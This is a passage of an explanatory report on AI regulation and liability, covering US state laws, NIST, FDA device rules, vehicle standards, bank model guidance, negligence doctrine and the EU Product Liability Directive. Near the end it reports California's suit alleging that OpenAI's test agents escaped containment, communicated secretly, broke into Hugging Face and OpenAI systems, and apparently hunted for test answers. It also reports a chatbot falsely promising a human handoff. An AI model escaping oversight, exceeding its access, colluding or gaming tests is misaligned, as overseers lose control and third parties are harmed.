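Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits address a weakness of the other two laws, under which a company writes its own framework and is the main judge of whether it has followed it.

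These requirements do very little for users of ordinary AI products. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the message sorter contributed to seven serious injuries a year at each of 50 clinics, the total would be 350 a year, but they would happen one at a time and so wouldn't meet that definition. The company that makes the sorter also isn't a frontier developer, though it may build on a frontier developer's model. That developer's published framework will describe its safeguards against engineered pandemics, but not how often the model misreads a patient's symptoms.

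### NIST's voluntary framework

Many American companies organise their work on AI risk around NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance published in January 2023. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In outline, a company assigns responsibility for risks, works out where and how its system could cause harm, tests for those harms, and acts on the results.

NIST's framework covers all three practices. NIST advises organisations to define and document human oversight, estimate the likelihood and size of each impact they identify, monitor systems after release, and be able to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use. But the framework does not prescribe a method such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) or set an acceptable error rate. A company can therefore say it follows the framework when it has only written down who its reviewers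 are, without measuring how many mistakes they catch.

A voluntary text gains legal force when a statute rewards companies for following it, as Colorado's 2024 act did. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a deployer's risk programme had to be reasonable in light of NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable text. SB 26-189 contains no such clause, so the best-known provision of this kind was removed before companies could use it.

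Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence has limited use because the act mainly prohibits developing or using AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination, so a company whose product fails by accident has usually not broken the law. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to describe how they take account of national and international standards, but gives them no immunity for doing so.

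### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also told other departments to identify these laws and use federal funding to pressure states. An executive order can't overturn a state law without an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

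EPIC reports that the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado, in which xAI argues that the 2024 act violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. EPIC thinks some or all of the claims may now be moot because the legislature has removed many of the disputed provisions.

A 2025 attempt in Congress to halt state AI regulation for ten years failed. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft known as the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years. Kelley notes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too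 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Congress had not passed a federal standard by early December 2026, and the dispute over overriding state laws continues, so developers have to prepare for the duties that start on 1 January. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move to override state laws since the order. Goodwin observes that federal pressure has not slowed state lawmaking, but lists that pressure among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its act.

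### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to the European model. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as health care, hiring, lending and energy. Companies that offer these systems must create and follow a risk-management plan, have people manage and supervise the systems, protect users, explain results as far as technically possible, and keep records of these measures. Providers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

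On paper, a company that sold the message sorter in Seoul could already have duties that its European competitors won't face until December 2027. But South Korea's penalties are much lighter than Europe's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A company that neglects human supervision would normally risk a fine only if it ignored an order to correct the problem.

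Singapore has no comparable statute and relies mainly on guidance. Its *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) suggests that companies choose the degree of human involvement based on the likelihood and severity of harm. For the message sorter, only one in 900 messages marked routine is urgent, but a missed stroke can disable someone for life. The framework leaves the company to decide how to weigh that low likelihood against the severity.

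Singapore issued a further framework, for AI agents, in January 2026. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, test agents before release and monitor them afterwards. It is more specific about agents than the EU AI Act, and Singapore could publish it quickly because it is only advice. A company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so, although it may still break the rules that apply to its industry.

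## In which industries are the practices already compulsory?

Makers of medical devices and cars have for decades had to look for dangerous faults and report accidents, and those duties apply to products that contain AI. Most general AI laws take effect in 2027 or later. American regulators have issued guidance on banks' models since the 1990s, but in 2026 they said they would not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it.

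### Medical devices: the risk file

The main text for device makers is ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. Its steps are much the same as those in the draft European standard on AI risk, from listing hazards to checking after release whether the remaining risk is still acceptable.

Like Article 9 of the EU AI Act, ISO 14971 puts safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. The message sorter's maker would therefore have to consider flagging messages at a lower level of suspicion before relying on a warning in the manual. It would record this in a risk management file, where an inspector can trace each hazard from the first analysis to the evidence that the remedy works. A companion guide, BS/AAMI 34971, applies the standard to machine learning and covers biased data, users who trust the product too much, and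 systems that keep learning.

In the United States, the legal duty comes from the FDA's quality-system rule. A new version took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). It replaced a decades-old regulation, and the FDA released its new inspection programme only three days before the change (Ropes & Gray, *A QMSR State of Mind*, 2026).

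ISO 13485 requires risk management during product development. It refers to ISO 14971 but does not require it, so a company may use another method, though it would have to persuade an inspector that the method is as good. *FDA Town Hall* (2026), one attendee's notes on an FDA briefing, reports that the agency expects design reviewers to make decisions independently.

An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, in *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2-year transition*, that the old regulation already explicitly covered risk management in its section on design. The new regulation extends risk management throughout the quality system.

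These rules apply only to software that legally counts as a device. Epic sold its sepsis model to hospitals without FDA clearance, so no regulator had checked the accuracy figures that the Michigan researchers later contradicted.

### Approval, and changes agreed in advance

The company keeps most of the risk file, but FDA inspectors can ask to see it. What the company must submit before sale depends on the device's risk. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The comparison product matters because a message sorter that misses 5% of urgent messages could look acceptable next to an older one that misses 6%.

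In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices submit a description of the model and its data, a risk assessment, results for relevant groups of patients, an account of what users will see, and information on how the company will monitor performance after release. These are recommendations, but a company that leaves out something the reviewers want can expect questions and delay, so the advice carries more weight than it would in a voluntary framework such as NIST's.

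Retraining a medical device's model can require a new submission to the FDA, as significant changes to a device normally do. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan must describe the changes the company intends to make, the protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan.

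For the message sorter, the plan might allow retraining every three months on recent messages. The protocol could require the new version to catch at least 95% of urgent messages overall and at least 93% in every age group when tested on messages the developers have never seen. A version that caught 97% overall but only 90% among patients over 65 would fail, and the clinic would keep the old one. The plan would not cover letting the tool answer patients, because that would be a new purpose. This arrangement rewards a company for working out in advance how an update could go wrong. The EU AI Act's exemption for older systems can instead penalize a company for fixing a faulty product, since redesigning the product can end the exemption.

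### What adverse-event reports miss

After release, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Most companies recall faulty devices themselves, but the FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

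In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on devices that use machine learning. The AI may have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

The study covers only reported events, so it can't show how many others never reached the FDA. But it does show that a report can arrive on time and still be useless for finding a fault in a model. The reporting system developed around equipment that visibly breaks. When the message sorter marks a message about a stroke as routine, nothing visibly breaks, and the nurse who later hears about the stroke may not know that the software handled the message. A more useful report would include the model version, the score and the threshold, which the company can supply only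 if it logged them.

### Three standards for vehicles

Carmakers have separate standards for different sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, such as a camera that loses power. ISO 21448 covers harm from foreseeable misuse and from systems that work as built but aren't good enough for the situation. In the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the software did not recognise a pedestrian although nothing had broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI, including the choice of training data.

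If the message sorter had equivalent standards, its version of ISO 26262 would cover a server outage, its version of ISO 21448 would cover a missed message, and its version of ISO/PAS 8800 would cover gaps in its training data.

ISO 26262 also shows how much a safety analysis can depend on the person in control. Analysts rate each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm (up to 4), and for how hard it is for people to control (up to 3). The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with the strictest development requirements at D. The standard sets out the levels in a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result: a total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D.

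Suppose a fault could kill someone (3), matters in everyday driving (4), and is easy for almost any driver to correct (1). The total is 8, so the level is B. If nobody is at the wheel, the analyst will usually have to rate control at 3, and the same fault moves to level D. Removing the human overseer therefore explicitly requires extra engineering from the developer, whereas the developer of an office product faces no comparable requirement for removing a reviewer.

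No American law requires a carmaker to follow any of these standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety rules, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and require recalls afterwards.

### Crash reports

American law does require crash reporting. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to named manufacturers and operators of automated driving systems, and to makers of driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed at the same time. These companies must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

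A company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Makers of these systems must report most lesser crashes monthly, including any with expected damage above $1,000. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so leaving one crash unreported for 30 days could cost about $836,000.

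The order has a well-designed feature that other reporting rules could copy. A company has to report a crash even if it doesn't believe its software was at fault, and the reporting deadline runs from when it hears of the crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, the company judges whether its system was a likely cause, even though it has the most to lose.

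The data still have gaps. Companies must report crashes but not the distance driven, so the data can't be used to compare crash rates. A company with 50 crashes in ten million miles has a much better record than one with five in 100,000. When NHTSA revised the order, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep it in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, but objected that the revision dropped some reports and did little about companies that fail to report. NHTSA was consulting on extending and modifying the programme in May 2026, when Consumer Reports (2026) submitted comments.

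### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still struck her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, dragging her about six metres. The designers had intended pulling over to put the car in a safe state, as it would have after most collisions. Their failure-mode analysis needed a separate row for collisions that leave someone under the car.

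California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that another government agency had told the department about it. Cruise maintained it had shown officials the whole video. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. NHTSA found that Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market.

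The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads at once, which a $1.5 million fine almost a year later could not have done. The state could do this because it already required a permit. The case also shows why a regulator needs more than one source of information, since the company's first account omitted the most important fact.

### The United Nations rules and the safety case

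In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Governments voted on identical requirements under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Members of a 1958 agreement, including the EU and Japan, must accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such requirement.

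The rules were not yet in force in early December. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to start within about a month of the vote, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has set separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

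The UN rules centre on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an analysis of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority reviews the case and audits whether the manufacturer has considered enough driving situations. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, record driving data, monitor its vehicles in use and report significant safety events.

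A safety case for the message sorter might start with the claim that urgent patients wait no longer than they did when staff read messages in order of arrival. The company would support it with test results, waiting times and the share of planted messages that nurses catch. An assessor would look for the weakest step, perhaps the assumption that past messages resemble those from patients who play down their symptoms. FMEA can supply some of the evidence, but its table doesn't include an argument that the whole product is safe enough.

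This approach is weak because the manufacturer chooses the claims and the assessor has no fixed number to test them against. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft global text makes general demands, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Two competent authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. Because the 1958 agreement makes approvals valid across its members, a manufacturer could take a weak case to the most lenient authority.

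Engineers could tune a car to pass a fixed test. According to a minutes-style summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters chose to rely more on the safety case, the management system and reports on cars in use than on pass/fail tests. That seems right for a car that must handle widely varying traffic, provided the authorities hire people who can challenge a safety case.

American developers don't have to make such a safety case to NHTSA. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. It also notes that the text is less prescriptive than typical American vehicle standards, which federal law requires to be specific and objective. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and comments are open until July 2027, according to its notice on GlobalAutoRegs.

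### Banking: guidance without force

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to detect fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) set out how banks should control the risk that a model is wrong or misused. Its main idea was "effective challenge", in which informed people without a stake in the model look for its flaws and have enough influence to get them fixed. The nurses' supervisor in the earlier example, who raised the flagging threshold without knowing the downsides, would have benefited from such a critic.

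On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
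| AI | No specific exclusion | Excludes generative and agentic AI; covers other AI models |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built nor use the model | Rigour of the review matters more than how the bank is organised |
| List of models | Banks should keep one | Described as common practice |

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not an agent that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers must sort out many of their concerns about the excluded systems themselves. This leaves banks with the least guidance on the systems they understand least,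 although the agencies had a fair reason not to apply methods designed for numerical estimates to a system that writes text and takes actions.

The agencies wrote that, even for the models it covers, the guidance has no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it endangers itself. SR 11-7 was also officially guidance, but it told all banks to make sure their policies and procedures were consistent with its "supervisory expectations".

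Supervisors have since paid more attention to AI without creating duties. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination but have not mandated particular practices. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, gained a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI.

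The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and the framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) lists sixteen components, among them people in and on the loop, testing, and performance monitoring. The framework bases risk on what a system can do, so a simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sound principle, and it would rank a message sorter that can cancel appointments as riskier than one that only labels messages.

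The OCC wrote that control "could" increase with the consequences of failure, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

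A bank has its own reason to catch a model that approves bad loans, because it loses money when borrowers default. That is one defence of the light approach, but it doesn't cover good applicants whom the model wrongly refuses. The bank loses a little profit on each of them and will probably never find out, since nobody can observe whether a person would have repaid a loan they didn't get.

### What makes a duty bite?

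| | Before use | After release | If the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | FDA review of most higher-risk devices; risk file open to inspection | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Recall, which the FDA can order |
| Automated vehicles (US) | Manufacturer certifies the vehicle; some states require permits | Crash reports within five days or monthly | Recall; suspension of a state permit |
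| Automated vehicles (UN regulation, expected January 2027) | Authority reviews the safety case | Monitoring and reports of significant events | Authority can withdraw approval |
| Bank models (US) | Bank normally validates the model itself | Bank monitors as it sees fit; examiners ask questions | Action only for unsafe practices or breaches of law |

Bank examiners have better access than either of the other regulators. They visit regularly and can read almost anything. But access alone evidently doesn't make a practice compulsory, because without a definite duty the examiners can't point to a missing document or a missed deadline.

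A regulator has the most leverage before it approves a product, because the company can't sell the product until it has answered the regulator's questions. But the regulator has only the evidence available at that time, most of it produced by the company, and can't see how the product will perform after the patient population changes.

The power to stop a product has the quickest effect, as Cruise learned, and it gives companies a reason to take the other duties seriously. Regulators can use it only if they know something is wrong. Failures in cars are relatively easy to notice because a crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report. A missed message or a wrongly refused loan leaves none of these, so a recall power by itself would do little for the patients or applicants affected.

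For products that can fail without anyone noticing, the most valuable duty would be to search for failures and report the outcome whatever the cause. A health regulator could borrow NHTSA's approach and require a report whenever a patient goes to hospital as an emergency within two days of sending a message that the tool marked as routine. Many of those patients would have fallen ill anyway, but the company would no longer decide which cases counted, and the regulator could compare rates between products.

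## Can a developer be held liable for leaving them out?

A court can hold a developer liable for omitting a precaution that no statute or regulator required. The injured person usually sues for negligence, and has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. This section describes American rules, which vary between states, before turning to Europe.

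### What reasonable care requires

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a missing human overseer. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour and hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody knew it was leaking, so it sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is less than P × L, leaving out the precaution is negligent. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

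The same test applies to the message sorter. Reading a random tenth of the routine messages takes a nurse about 550 hours a year, or roughly $33,000 at $60 an hour. Suppose, as before, that one in a hundred missed patients comes to serious harm. Suppose also that the nurse recognises every urgent message in time, and that a serious injury costs $500,000.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Serious injuries prevented per year | Loss avoided per year |
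|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse reads a random tenth | $33,000 | 0.73 | $365,000 |
| Nurse reads the tenth closest to the threshold | $33,000 | 3.65 | $1.8 million |
| Nurse reads all routine messages | $329,000 | 7.3 | $3.65 million |

The random audit easily passes Hand's test. It would still pass if the nurse recognised only half of the urgent messages, or if an injury cost as little as $50,000. But reading every message also passes, so a clinic that ran the audit could still be negligent for not doing more. The result also depends on guesses about injuries and their cost. Hand later conceded that courts can rarely quantify these factors, and juries mostly use the test as a way of thinking.

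The nurse's wages are the clinic's burden. The company only has to write software that draws the sample and an instruction telling the clinic to read it. If that cost $50,000 once and the company had 50 clinics as customers, its burden would be $1,000 per clinic, so the company would find the omission harder to defend than the clinic would.

The company might reply that none of its competitors offers an audit. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed storm warnings that would have led them to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers, but Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what precautions are required.

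Common practice still counts as evidence, and the barge owners' case was stronger because radio receivers were cheap and known to work. The argument therefore applies better to logs and audits than to on-screen explanations of the AI's output, which have had mixed results in experiments.

Causation is a bigger obstacle. A claimant normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented their own injury, but an audit of a random tenth of messages had only a 10% chance of including theirs. Suppose instead that the tool's miss rate had doubled two months before the injury. The audit would have had an 88% chance of raising an alarm in that time, but only half of the misses come from the increase, so the chance that an audit would have saved this patient is at most 44%. If the rate had tripled, the chance would be about two-thirds and the patient could win. Some states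 let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery in medical cases. Where such claims aren't allowed, a company can omit an audit that was plainly worth its cost and still defeat the claims of most people it harmed.

### Is software a product?

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. Many courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. California's courts also let some claimants rely on what ordinary consumers expect. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn, for instance if the message sorter's instructions didn't mention that it misses 5% of urgent messages.

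All three practices are relevant to a liability claim. A failure-mode analysis lists alternative designs in its actions column. The lack of a control for changing labels could itself be a design defect. Through monitoring, the company learns what it has to warn about.

Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Strict liability developed around physical goods, and a chatbot's answers can look more like a service or speech. Slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explain that the label matters because, if a chatbot is a product, a well-developed body of liability law applies to it at once.

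Claimants can partly avoid the dispute by suing for negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

### What courts have decided so far

| Case | Stage | What a court or jury has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settlement agreed in January 2026 | Most claims could proceed; no finding on liability |
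| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Pending in San Francisco | Coordination with similar suits; no finding on liability |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Jury verdict in August 2025; Tesla said it would appeal | Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Filed on 14 October 2026 | Nothing yet |
| *California v. OpenAI* | Filed on 16 November 2026 | Nothing yet |

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*).

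Conway wrote only that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The headline overstates this, as does the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia and which takes the ruling to mean that the output is not protected speech. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because the case settled, no appeal court will review it.

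Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. According to Anderson Kill, a law firm, they claim negligence and strict liability, and argue that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

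The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human, but did not connect him to anyone and carried on (summarised in McGuireWoods, 2025). Falsely offering human oversight could be worse than offering none, because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

A San Francisco judge coordinated the first of these cases early in 2026. By 1 December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability. In a separate Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says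 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

*Benavides v. Tesla* did reach a verdict, and it concerned an overseer who wasn't watching. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida dropped his phone, reached for it and drove through a junction into a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive.

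The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and a third on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. A company therefore can't assume that an inattentive supervisor will bear all the blame, at least if it could have predicted the inattention.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that Iowa adds a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

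These are consumer protection claims, so the states don't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and orders to change the product, and some want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can demonstrate they are aligned with human values. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users. According to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026), Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and a federal judge sent it back to state court.

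California's suit, over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, relates more closely to monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents also compromised parts of its own research systems. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

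The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, only when Hugging Face told it.

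California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman says in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit appears to single it out for something every major lab has found.

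*The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this reply won't be enough by itself, although California is not suing for negligence. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim depends on whether software is a product, which helps the state when the models were never on sale.

The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 for every violation. The fines would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. In either case, an order to monitor tests properly would probably have more effect than the fine.

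### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

EU member states must write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, whereas American courts are still debating whether it is one. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, so they will affect the message sorter about a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties do.

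A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could argue that the defect had appeared after the sale. Now it can't use that defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that was within its control. Suppose the clinic's patients grow older, the message sorter's misses increase, and the company could have sent the clinic a better version. The company can't avoid liability by showing that the tool was good enough on the day it was sold, so it has a reason to monitor how well the tool works after the sale.

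The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. As Bauer notes, courts can then presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm. They must do so in certain situations unless the company proves otherwise:

- **Refusal to disclose:** the court presumes a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence that it has.
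- **Breach of safety law:** it presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- **Technical complexity:** it presumes a defect, causation or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so a company that never kept logs does not breach it by failing to produce them. A patient would then have to rely on technical complexity and show at least that a defect was likely. The AI Act's logging duty should reduce this problem once it applies. From December 2027, a breach of the Act's oversight requirements could also support the presumption about safety law.

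The company can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may limit this defence. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. This makes the rule better than Colorado's new disclosure duty, which covers only known problems.

A patient's rights depend on the national statute, since a directive binds governments. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Courts there still apply the old law, but they must interpret it in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

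The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover a job applicant rejected by a biased tool. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims of that kind easier, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025. Wilson and colleagues cite an argument that the proposal, by excluding systems in which a human played a role, gave companies a reason to describe their products vaguely as having a "human in the loop".

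### Does a candid failure analysis help the company or hurt it?

Either side in a lawsuit can use voluntary standards as evidence. A patient's expert could point to ISO 14971 or NIST's framework to show that the practice was well known and that a competent company would have adopted it. The company could cite the same text to show that it took care. Compliance helps the company but rarely settles the matter, especially if the standard lets the company choose its own acceptable error rate. Breaking a safety statute is more serious and in many states can establish negligence by itself.

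The company's own risk file is the strongest evidence, and either party may want to use it. Suppose the file gives a missed message a severity of 10 and recommends that a nurse read a daily sample. If the company built the sampling tool, it can use the file as evidence of care. Otherwise, the plaintiff can use it to show that the company knew about the danger and the remedy and did nothing.

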